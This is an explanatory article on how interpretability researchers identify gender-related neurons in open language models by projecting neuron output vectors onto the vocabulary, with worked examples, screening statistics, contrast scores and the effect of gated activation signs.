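# Gender neurons in open language models: reading pronoun, name and gendered-noun neurons through the output tokens they promote and suppress

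## What a feed-forward neuron is and how gender shows up in a model's vocabulary

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Most of the learned numbers in a layer are in its feed-forward block, which contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the text so far, and when it fires, it adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the model's running calculation.

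Some of these neurons affect gendered words. When one fires, it makes words like "she" and "actress" more likely and words like "he" and "boy" less likely, or the reverse. Anyone who has the model's weights can find which words a neuron promotes and which it suppresses by comparing the neuron's fixed output vector with the vector for each word in the vocabulary. This doesn't require running any text through the model.

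For some years, most researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. They trained second networks to find cleaner units instead. Recently, some researchers have begun to return to single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts each neuron's positive and negative firings separately. The figure is preliminary, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on the threshold for what counts as "one thing".

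### From a sentence to a score for every token

A language model's tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed list of words, word pieces and punctuation marks. The list for Llama 3.1, a widely studied family of open models from Meta, has about 128,000 entries. A typical tokenizer splits "The princess lost" into three tokens: "The", " princess" and " lost". The space before a word is part of its token.

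*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tests a very small model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, on the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gave " her" a probability of 0.586. This prediction combines two facts, that a possessive is likely to follow "lost" and that the owner is likely to be female. The word "lost" supplies only the first, so something has to carry the second over from "princess".

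The machinery is easiest to follow in the equations that Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, set out. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer then adds two things to it:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + A_l + F_l$$

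Here $h_l$ is the stream at one position after layer $l$, $A_l$ is what the layer's attention block adds and $F_l$ is what its feed-forward block adds. Real models also rescale the vector at several points, which the equation leaves out. Both blocks only add to the stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions, and it makes sense to ask what one small part of the model contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block has several heads, and each head computes a weighted sum over the current and earlier positions, with weights that depend on the vectors there. In the princess sentence, only attention can carry the information that the princess is female from the second position to the third. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, using the information attention has already gathered there.

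After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Under this formula, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. The effect of raising one token's logit depends on that token's starting probability, as a calculation from the formula (not a measurement) shows. If part of the model adds 1 to the logit of " her" and leaves the others alone, the odds of " her" grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.72, and a probability of 0.586 becomes 0.79. The same increase raises a probability of one in a thousand to only about 2.7 in a thousand. A neuron can therefore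 strongly promote "herself" without visibly changing what the model writes.

### One neuron, two descriptions

Inside the feed-forward block, the contribution $F$ is itself a sum, with one term per neuron:

$$F = \sum_k m_k v_k, \qquad m_k = \sigma(u_k \cdot x)$$

The vector $x$ is the residual stream as the block receives it. Neuron $k$ has a vector $u_k$ that determines what it responds to: the more closely $u_k$ matches $x$, the larger their product. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ turns that product into the activation $m_k$, a single number. The neuron then adds $m_k$ times its output vector $v_k$ to the stream. Yu and Ananiadou call the two vectors the subkey and the subvalue, and count the pair as one neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also uses "neuron" for a hidden unit of the block whose output is one number. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336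 such units in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total.

In most recent open models, $m_k$ is instead the product of two terms, one of which acts as a gate, so the activation can be clearly positive or clearly negative. The output vector still stays the same from one text to the next.

One can therefore describe a neuron by its input or by its output. To describe its input, one runs a large amount of text through the model, collects the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly and identifies what they have in common. To describe its output, one looks at $v_k$, usually by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. The two descriptions need not resemble each other, because $u_k$ and $v_k$ are separate sets of learned numbers.

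A description of what makes a neuron fire can give no indication of which tokens it promotes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds the token "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what makes this neuron fire does not mention John, so someone who had only that description would have no reason to suspect that a first name was involved.

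Yu and Ananiadou found an example more directly related to gender in the older model Llama-7B. After "The nurse is a", the model ranked "woman" 15th among possible next tokens and "man" 109th. After "The guard is a", it ranked "man" 4th and "woman" 189th. One of the neurons involved, neuron 17 in layer 11, has an output vector that promotes "herself", "woman", "actress", "lady", "girl" and "femme", and suppresses "himself", "male", "mascul", "Male", "gentlemen" and "boy". Its activation was 0.15 in the nurse sentence and −0.04 in the guard sentence. So a job title activates the neuron, but the neuron promotes feminine words in general, and "nurse" is not among its top six tokens.

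In this example, the neuron fires at "nurse", where the next token is "is", so promoting "woman" there doesn't help predict the next token. The neuron can affect the prediction of "woman" two tokens later only indirectly, through attention and then later layers. A direct effect would add to the logits at the position where the prediction happens. The token list still shows that the neuron's vector points in a feminine direction, but it lists the words the neuron would promote directly, not its indirect effect in this sentence.

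Which neurons count as "gender neurons" also depends on whether they are selected by input or output. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) selects them by input, keeping neurons whose activations singled out one category when Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 processed feminine, masculine and neutral sentences. On the larger of the paper's two datasets, these neurons are concentrated in the first one to three layers. Yu and Ananiadou ranked neurons by their contribution to a gendered prediction and then read the output vectors, and the feed-forward gender neurons they list are in layers 11, 14 and 20. The comparison is loose because the models differ. Even so, the similar names don't establish that the two groups studied the same objects. One would expect early layers to contain neurons that merely detect the word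 "she" in the text, and such a neuron need not promote "she" as the next word.

### Gendered words as tokens

A model's vocabulary has several entries for the word "her". The strings " her", "her", " Her", "Her" and " HER" are separate tokens, each with its own row in the unembedding matrix and its own logit. The tokenizer doesn't connect them, so the model has to learn from its training text that they are forms of the same word.

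It does learn this, judging by a page on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of the internals of open models, for a unit in OpenAI's early model GPT-2 small. (The unit is a sparse-autoencoder feature, found by a second network trained on the model's activations, and not a neuron, but the catalogue lists its promoted tokens in the same way.) The ten tokens it promotes most come from four English words. Four are variants of "her" and four are variants of "she", differing in capitals or in the leading space, and the other two are " herself" and " hers". Their scores run from 3.09 for " her" down to 1.74 for " She". The tokens it suppresses most are fragments such as "rahim" and "gaard", at around −0.55. Neither "he" nor "his" is among them, so a unit can promote feminine words without suppressing masculine ones to any notable degree.

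The feminine and masculine pronouns do not correspond one to one, either. English uses "her" both as an object ("saw her") and as a possessive ("her crown"), where the masculine forms are "him" and "his". It uses "his" both before a noun ("his crown") and on its own ("the crown is his"), where the feminine forms are "her" and "hers". A neuron that promotes possessives might promote both "his" and "her", and one that promotes objects might promote both "him" and "her". The token "her" alone therefore does not show whether a neuron promotes possessives or objects.

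Paired nouns can differ in how clearly they signal gender. As You and colleagues point out, "actor" can refer to a man or to anyone in the profession, while "actress" is only feminine. They therefore required each test sentence to contain a matching pronoun along with the noun. A token list has no accompanying pronoun to settle the gender, so "actor" on a list is weaker evidence of masculinity than "actress" is of femininity. Token lists also contain pieces of words, such as "mascul" in the Llama-7B list above, which is presumably the start of "masculine" and related words.

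First names are the messiest group. Common ones tend to have their own token, but rarer ones are split into two or more. "Marguerite", for example, might become "Marg", "uer" and "ite" (an invented split, since every tokenizer differs). *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) matches the number of tokens when swapping a feminine name for a masculine one in its prompts, because its method needs both versions to have the same length. In a token list, the first piece of a split name is ambiguous because it may begin several names, of either gender, or a word that isn't a name. Whole-token names can mislead too, because some are also ordinary English words, such as "Mark", "Jack" and "Carol", which are all on *GKnow*'s list of twenty names.

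For neutral forms, Veloso and Schütze count "they" where a prompt calls for a pronoun and "person" where it calls for a gender. You et al. use "they", "person" and "individual", among others. But singular and plural "they" are the same token, so a neuron that promotes "they" and suppresses "she" and "he" may represent either gender neutrality or more than one person. Distinguishing the two requires the input description or an experiment, because the output list is not enough.

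### Four things that go by the name of gender

A model may favour "she" for very different reasons, and discussions of gender neurons go wrong when they merge them.

In languages such as French and German, nouns have a grammatical gender, and other words in the sentence must agree with it. The French noun *sentinelle* ("sentry") is feminine even when the sentry is a man. English has no such system.

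Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning. A mother or a princess, for example, is female by definition. Veloso and Schütze call this factual gender, and draw on word lists that include "brother", "niece", "viscount" and "milkmaid". Their benchmark of gender prompts covers only English.

Names are linked to gender by custom. Most people called Mary are women, but the name does not mean "woman", and "Andrea" is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in England. Veloso and Schütze count names as factual gender because other researchers do, but add that inferring someone's gender from a name can be wrong or problematic.

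A stereotype is the association of a word like "nurse" with one gender when the word's meaning doesn't require it. The test is whether using the other pronoun would be an error. "The nurse said he was tired" is a natural sentence, but in "The princess said he was tired", readers would assume "he" is someone else.

Models respond to these cues with different strength. Veloso and Schütze gave Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, an open model, unfinished sentences such as "Mary is nice, isn't", and recorded the average probability of the pronoun that the cue would lead one to expect:

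| Cue in the prompt | "she", Llama | "he", Llama | "she", Olmo | "he", Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name (Mary, John) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Lexically gendered noun (sister, uncle) | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Explicit gender word (woman, male) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Stereotyped job or trait (nurse, pilot) | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Names score higher than nouns that are gendered by definition, which is a little surprising because names are linked to gender only by custom. In the bottom row, the masculine score is several times the feminine one. This may reflect stronger masculine stereotypes, but the models may also default to "he" for any unspecified person, in which case much of the 0.55 has nothing to do with words like "pilot". The table does not separate these two explanations. The stereotype lists also include the adjectives "feminine" and "masculine",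 which are hardly stereotypes.

All these cues lead to the same few output tokens. A neuron that promotes " she" has the same token list whether a name, a noun or a stereotype activated it, so identifying the cue requires looking at the neuron's input side.

### Why the weights have to be public

To compute a neuron's token list, a researcher needs the values in its output vector and in the unembedding matrix. A company that offers its model only through a chat window or a programming interface provides neither. If the company discloses the probabilities of likely next tokens, an outsider can see that " her" was more likely than " his", but can't see which of several hundred thousand neurons contributed, or switch one off to test its effect. Research on gender neurons therefore uses models whose weights anyone can download, such as GPT-2, Llama, Olmo and Qwen.

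Cammarata reports finding similarly readable neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. Lack of access to a model is a bigger obstacle than its size. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the labs knows whether the new neuron methods work on models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to carry over. That seems a reasonable guess for any closed model built from ordinary feed-forward blocks, though outsiders usually cannot confirm that a closed model is built that way.

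## How a neuron's output vector becomes a list of tokens

Yu and Ananiadou's list for neuron 17 in layer 11 of Llama-7B runs from "herself" to "himself" and comes from one matrix multiplication. A few details of that calculation determine which words appear at the ends of the list and how much a high score means.

### The projection

Each neuron adds its term $m_k v_k$ to the residual stream. Some models also add a fixed bias vector that belongs to no neuron, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes it in its formula. At the end of the model, the stream is a sum that still includes all these terms.

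There the model normalises the stream before applying the unembedding matrix. It divides the whole vector by a measure of its size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. (One common version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates.) Write $c$ for one divided by the size, $\gamma$ for the learned weights and $w_t$ for the unembedding row of token $t$. Neuron $k$ then changes the logit of $t$ by

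$$\Delta z_t = c \, m_k \, s_t, \qquad s_t = w_t \cdot (\gamma \odot v_k)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The score $s_t$ depends only on the weights. The activation $m_k$ and the factor $c$ both change with the text, but they are the same for every token, so they stretch or shrink the list without reordering it (unless the activation is negative, which turns the list upside down).

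The scores for the whole vocabulary make up the token projection. Sorting them puts the most promoted tokens at one end and the most suppressed at the other. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) gives the same definition in its simplest form, output vector times unembedding matrix, for the gated neurons of current Llama and Gemma models. Computing the projection for one neuron of Llama-3.1-8B takes about half a billion multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second.

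As an example, an invented model has vectors with three coordinates and a vocabulary of four tokens. One of its neurons has the output vector (0.8, 0, −0.2), and all the normalisation weights are 1. In one sentence, the neuron's activation is 2 and $c$ is 1/4. Without the neuron, each token would have a probability of 0.25.

| Token (invented) | Unembedding row | Score | Change in logit | Probability with the neuron |
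|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | +0.4 | 0.367 |
| he | (−1, 0, 0) | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.165 |
| they | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.246 |
| the | (0, 0, 1) | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.222 |

The logit of "she" rises by 2 × 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the logit of "he" falls by the same amount. The logit of "she" minus that of "he" therefore rises by 0.8, which multiplies the odds of "she" over "he" by $e^{0.8}$, about 2.2. The probability of "they" falls from 0.25 to 0.246, even though the neuron doesn't change its logit, because the four probabilities must add up to one.

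Yu and Ananiadou rank neurons for a particular prediction by how much each neuron's contribution changes the predicted token's log-probability when added to the stream. For "she" in the table, that change would be log(0.367/0.25), or 0.38. Unlike the score of 0.8, which is the same for every sentence, this number applies to only one sentence.

### Normalisation weights and constants

Leaving out $\gamma$, as people often do, can change the list. If $\gamma$ in the invented model were (0.5, 1, 4), the output vector would effectively become (0.4, 0, −0.8). "She" and "he" would then score 0.4 and −0.4, while "the" would score −0.8 and become the most suppressed token, so the neuron would look much less like a gender neuron. Folding avoids this error by multiplying $\gamma$ into the unembedding matrix once, before any projection.

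Another problem is that adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding matrix changes the scores but not the model's predictions, which depend only on differences between logits. Adding (0, 0, 5) to all four rows of the original example changes the scores to −0.2, −1.8, −1 and −1.2, so every token, including "she", now looks suppressed.

Subtracting the mean score solves this. Both versions of the matrix then give 0.85 for "she", −0.75 for "he", 0.05 for "they" and −0.15 for "the". Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, centre the unembedding matrix for this reason before they compute anything from it. Centring never changes the order of a list, so it isn't needed to find the top ten words. It matters when interpreting a score's sign or its distance from zero. Even after centring, the sign is only a rough guide to whether a token gains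 or loses probability, since "they" has a score just above zero but lost probability.

### Where the method came from

The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix to the whole residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. In GPT-2, this often gives a sensible guess at the next token well before the last layer. If the whole stream can be read this way, the individual vectors that add up to it might be readable too.

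Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tried this on single neurons. They described the feed-forward block as a memory in which each neuron's input vector is a key that matches patterns in the text, and its output vector is the value that the match retrieves. Yu and Ananiadou's terms "subkey" and "subvalue" come from this description. Geva, Schuster and colleagues used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For ten random neurons in each layer, graduate students in language processing read the 25 training passages that activated the neuron most strongly. They found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

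The output vectors were harder to interpret. For each of the 65,536 neurons, the researchers checked whether the top token in its output vector's projection matched the next word in the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. The match rate rose from layer 11, reaching a maximum of 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary.

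That is thousands of times better than chance, but chance is a very easy baseline to beat because some words are much more common than others. A vector that always ranked "the" first would also do much better than a random draw. Some individual neurons are more convincing. The top token for neuron 881 in layer 15 was "part", which was the next word in 92% of the 50 passages that activated the neuron most strongly.

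Geva and colleagues suggested that the match is poor in lower layers because those layers may not use the same coordinates as the unembedding matrix. Corrected lenses, such as the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap use, are meant to correct for this.

The same experiments show that a single neuron determines little of the block's output by itself. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the top token for the block's total output was not the top token of any single neuron in it.

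Two years later, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the highest-scoring tokens made sense as a group, instead of requiring an exact match with the next word. They projected ten randomly chosen output vectors per layer from the Wikipedia model and the 12-layer GPT-2, 280 in all. Graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and marked any pattern shared by at least four of them. For comparison, the students did the same for random vectors whose coordinates had the same mean and spread as the real ones, and for the outputs of whole blocks.

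| What the researchers projected | Top tokens that fit a concept, Wikipedia model | Top tokens that fit a concept, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Outputs of whole blocks | 19.7% | 11.8% |

(The figures for neurons and blocks leave out groups of very common words and punctuation.)

So single neurons are easier to read than the blocks they belong to, and the lists contain real information. But the figures for random vectors are uncomfortably high, because people who are told to find a pattern in 30 words tend to find one. For the Wikipedia model, the students could label a group as semantic, syntactic or names. They found no semantic or syntactic groups in the random vectors, so the whole 22.7% must have been names. Because the vocabulary is full of names, a list with a dozen first names is weak evidence that a neuron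 has anything to do with names.

One of the paper's examples from the Wikipedia model is a vector that promotes pronouns. Its top tokens include "she" and "her" but also masculine and plural pronouns, so it is hardly a gender vector.

GPT-2 normalises the stream, but the researchers' formula left this step out. To see whether that mattered, they projected every output vector with and without normalisation and compared the top 30 tokens. The overlap, measured as shared tokens divided by all the tokens on either list, averaged 64.5%, or 23 to 24 shared tokens out of 30. A cluster of six or seven forms of "she" and "her" would probably remain on the list, but a single "actress" near the bottom might not. The overlap with random vectors was about zero, as expected, since two unrelated lists of 30 from a vocabulary of 50,257 would hardly ever share a token.

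Geva and colleagues also used the lists to change what a model wrote. In less than five minutes, they picked ten neurons in a 24-layer GPT-2 whose top tokens looked friendly or safe. One was neuron 2921 in layer 18, which had "thank", "thanks" and "apologies" among its top ten. They then held the ten neurons' activations at 3 while the model continued prompts chosen to provoke abuse. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting text in general. When an automatic toxicity rating chose the ten neurons instead, the share fell only to 52.7%, so the result depended a good deal on a person's judgment of which lists were relevant.

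### Screening many neurons at once

Projecting all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B gives nearly 60 billion scores. Nobody can read that many, so researchers first describe the shape of each neuron's scores with a few statistics. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, a mean score of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, these are

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t (s_t-\mu)^2, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{s_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{s_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

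The variance, $\sigma^2$, measures how widely the neuron's scores vary across the vocabulary. Skew is positive when the extreme scores lie mostly above the mean and negative when they lie mostly below it. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest sit close together. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and some papers subtract 3 and report "excess" kurtosis.

Gurnee and colleagues used these numbers to sort neurons in five copies of GPT-2 medium that differ only in their random starting weights. They computed the statistics from cosines, which divide each score by the lengths of the two vectors, so that neurons with long output vectors don't dominate. Three kinds of neuron stood out:

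- Prediction neurons raise a coherent set of tokens and leave most others roughly alone. Their kurtosis is high and their skew positive. One of them raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
- Suppression neurons lower a coherent set, so their kurtosis is high and their skew negative. One lowers tokens that contain an opening bracket.
- Partition neurons split the vocabulary in two and show up through high variance. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

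Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of the model, then suddenly give way to suppression neurons near the end. All five copies show this pattern, and so, largely, do five models from another family, Pythia, with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Geva and colleagues concluded in 2022 that feed-forward blocks work mainly by promoting tokens, although they too saw strong negative scores in the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues revise this conclusion, finding that late blocks both promote and suppress tokens.

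Suppression neurons could also easily mislead someone studying gender, because they fire far more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that such neurons correct the model's confidence when a year is plausible but not certain. If some neurons work the same way for pronouns, a neuron that suppresses "she" would be most active just before "she", and the passages that activate it most would make it look as if it promotes "she".

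A neuron with very low variance can still affect the model's output. In one copy of GPT-2 medium, neuron 945 in layer 23 has the model's lowest variance, yet its weights are among the largest. Its output vector points in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. When the neuron fires strongly, the norm of the residual stream grows, so normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink towards one another. This lowers the model's confidence in its prediction but leaves the ranking of the tokens largely unchanged. The projection formula doesn't capture this effect because it treats $c$ as given.

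Gender neurons fit awkwardly into the three classes. Suppose a neuron acts on a hypothetical vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, giving ten feminine tokens a score of 1, ten masculine tokens a score of −1 and every other token a score of 0. The scores have a kurtosis of 2,500, but their skew is 0 because the positive and negative scores balance, so the neuron counts as neither a prediction nor a suppression neuron. Their variance is only 0.0004, so it isn't a partition neuron either.

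Real neurons also give every other token a small score. If those scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the kurtosis drops from 2,500 to about 6.5. The twenty gendered tokens are still nearly ten standard deviations from the mean, and anyone reading the list would quickly recognise the pattern. But requiring a kurtosis above 10, as Gurnee and colleagues do in one of their analyses, would exclude this neuron.

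In gated models the sign of the skew no longer separates prediction from suppression, because gated neurons can also have negative activations. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) therefore combines the sign of the skew with the angle between the neuron's two input vectors. Its thresholds are set for convenience. The variance threshold is set so that 1,000 neurons count as partition neurons, and the excess kurtosis has to exceed about 231, a value chosen so that the classes don't overlap. Counts of neurons per class in such work are therefore weak evidence of how many neurons of each kind a model actually has.

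Kurtosis carries some information about meaning. As the starting point for ROTATE, their method for splitting a neuron into simpler directions, Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that other researchers had already tied to a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron ranked at the 90th percentile for kurtosis in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B. In Llama-2-7B, then, half of the known concept neurons had lower kurtosis than the top tenth of random ones. It is therefore reasonable to read the token lists of high-kurtosis neurons first, but not to ignore the rest.

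### A contrast score for gender

None of these statistics shows what the extreme tokens are about. Gurnee and colleagues handled that with several hundred automatic tests. Each one labels every token yes or no, for instance by whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's scores the label explains:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2_{\text{no}} + \beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{yes}}}{\sigma^2}$$

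Here $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the label, and $\sigma^2_{\text{yes}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{no}}$ are the variances within the groups with and without it. The test suits large classes, such as tokens that begin with a space, but it is not sensitive enough for gender. In the invented vocabulary of 50,000, the label "feminine" explains only about 2% of the noisy neuron's variance because ten tokens contribute little to the total.

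A better measure looks only at gendered tokens. Choose a set $F$ of feminine tokens and a set $M$ of masculine ones, and subtract one mean score from the other:

$$G_k = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t\in F} s_t - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M} s_t = (\gamma \odot v_k)\cdot(\bar w_F - \bar w_M)$$

With only "she" and "he" in the sets, the neuron in the four-token example has a contrast score of 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6. Any constant in the scores cancels, so this measure doesn't need centring. On the right-hand side, $\bar w_F$ and $\bar w_M$ are the average unembedding rows of the two sets. The score is therefore a dot product with one fixed direction, which a researcher can compute once and use to score every neuron in a model almost instantly.

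Yu and Ananiadou print words without their scores, but the lists are clear enough to show whether a neuron's contrast score would be positive or negative. Neuron 3114 in layer 20 of Llama-7B has "herself", "mother", "woman", "daughter", "sister" and "mom" at the top and "himself", "son", "male", "father", "brother" and "boy" at the bottom, so its score would be positive for almost any sensible choice of words. Neuron 6938 in layer 14 has "himself", "male", "Male", "mascul", "males", "his" and "boy" at the top and "herself", "woman", "lady", "actress", "women" and "girl" at the bottom, so its score would be negative.

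The choice of words matters more for weaker neurons. A set with "she" and "her" against "he" and "his" is not grammatically balanced, so a neuron that promotes possessives can get a gender score. Similarly, if the masculine words are more common on average, a neuron that promotes all common words will look masculine. Matching word pairs for capitalization, leading spaces, grammatical role and rough frequency avoids most of these problems.

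Reporting the two means next to their difference also helps. A contrast of 0.5 may come from a neuron that raises feminine words by 0.5 and leaves masculine ones unchanged, or from one that raises feminine words by 2 and masculine ones by 1.5 and is therefore mostly a neuron for words about people.

Even a vector with no connection to gender will have a nonzero contrast score, so scores need to be compared with a baseline. The vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, and the cosine between a random vector of that length and any fixed direction has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. The model has 458,752 neurons. Among that many random vectors, about 1,240 would score more than three standard deviations from zero, and about 29 more than four. A list of the twenty most "gendered" neurons in a model with random weights would therefore still contain scores high enough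 to look meaningful.

Comparing against purely random vectors is also too lenient, because real output vectors point in some directions more often than others. Geva and colleagues use random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, which is a little stricter. Another option is to compute the same contrast for each neuron using many pairs of word sets that are unrelated to gender but match $F$ and $M$ in size and frequency. If a neuron's gender score is no larger than its scores for these sets, it probably just has large scores in general.

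When comparing activations between models, Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons were special by replacing a layer's neurons with random mixtures of them. The same control can be applied to output vectors. Randomly rotating a layer's output vectors into one another preserves the sum of their squared contrast scores, so the total amount of gender information stays the same and only its distribution over units changes. If the highest-scoring neurons score well above the highest-scoring mixtures, the layer concentrates gender information in particular neurons. Otherwise, the layer may still add a lot of gender information to the residual stream, but its individual neurons are no better a place to look for it than any other set of directions.

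## Why the sign of the activation decides which list applies

A negative activation swaps the tokens a neuron promotes with those it suppresses. This hardly matters in older models, where strong activations are always positive, but in most current models they can have either sign.

### Older models

In GPT-2, the function that turns a neuron's input match, $a$, into its activation is GELU:

$$\text{GELU}(a) = a\,\Phi(a)$$

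Here $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a random number from a standard bell curve is below $a$. An input of 3 gives 2.996, and an input of −3 gives −0.004. GELU has no upper limit but never falls below about −0.17. So if a GPT-2 neuron has "she" at the top of its list and "he" at the bottom, it can strongly promote "she" but not "he", and "promoted" and "suppressed" are accurate labels for the two ends of its list.

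Weak negative activations can still matter a good deal in combination, even though a single one barely changes the logits. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) examines a small group of neurons that respond very differently to similar inputs, often words like determiners and prepositions. It reports that setting only the negative inputs to these neurons' activation functions to zero made the model do much worse on BLiMP, a test built from pairs of sentences in which one has a grammatical error. Doing the same to a much larger number of ordinary neurons left the model's grammar largely intact.

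### The gate and the up value

Llama, Qwen and OLMo models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two input vectors. Its activation is

$$m = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

The first product, $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$, is the gate value, and the second is the up value. SiLU, also called Swish, has a minimum of about −0.28 and much the same shape as GELU, which Gemma models use instead. A clearly negative gate value therefore nearly switches the neuron off. The up value doesn't pass through this function, so it can be large in either direction.

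Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, distinguish four combinations of signs. With invented values of 3 or −3 for the gate and 2 or −2 for the up value, they work out as follows:

| Gate value | Up value | Activation | Which end of the list gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | top, strongly |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | bottom, strongly |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | bottom, weakly |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | top, weakly |

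Changing the gate value from $g$ to $-g$ shrinks the activation by a factor of $e^g$, which is about 20 here. So large activations, whether positive or negative, normally require a positive gate value. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that in real gated models, most large activations had a positive gate value, and among those, positive and negative up values were about equally common.

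The invented neuron from the four-token example shows what a negative activation does to gendered words. Its activation is now −1 instead of 2:

| Token (invented) | Score | Change in logit at −1 | Probability at 2 | Probability at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.367 | 0.200 |
| he | −0.8 | +0.2 | 0.165 | 0.299 |
| they | 0 | 0 | 0.246 | 0.244 |
| the | −0.2 | +0.05 | 0.222 | 0.257 |

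The odds of "he" over "she" are now $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. Nothing about the neuron's weights or its token list has changed.

One gated neuron can therefore promote pronouns of both genders. Suppose its gate value is positive wherever a pronoun for a person is likely, and its up value is positive for women and negative for men. It will then use the same output vector to promote "she" in sentences about women and "he" in sentences about men, so the label "she neuron" would describe only half of what it does.

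Yu and Ananiadou's neuron 17 in layer 11 of Llama-7B may work a little like this. Its activation was slightly negative in the guard sentence, so it pushed weakly towards "himself". But the activation alone doesn't show whether such a small value came from an open gate with a weak up value or from a nearly closed gate.

### Top and bottom are interchangeable

In a gated neuron, it is arbitrary which words are at the top. If one reverses the signs of both the up vector and the output vector, the two changes cancel:

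$$\text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(-w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)\,(-v) = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)\,v$$

The model's behaviour stays the same, but the token list is reversed, so training doesn't favour either version. Reversing the gate vector would change the model's behaviour, because SiLU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

Two papers describe neuron 9634 in layer 31, the last layer of OLMo-7B, with opposite signs. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, an earlier paper by Gerstner and Schütze, its output vector points away from "again", which puts that word at the bottom of the list. In *GLUScope*, the output vector points towards "again". Both descriptions are correct because the up vector is also reversed.

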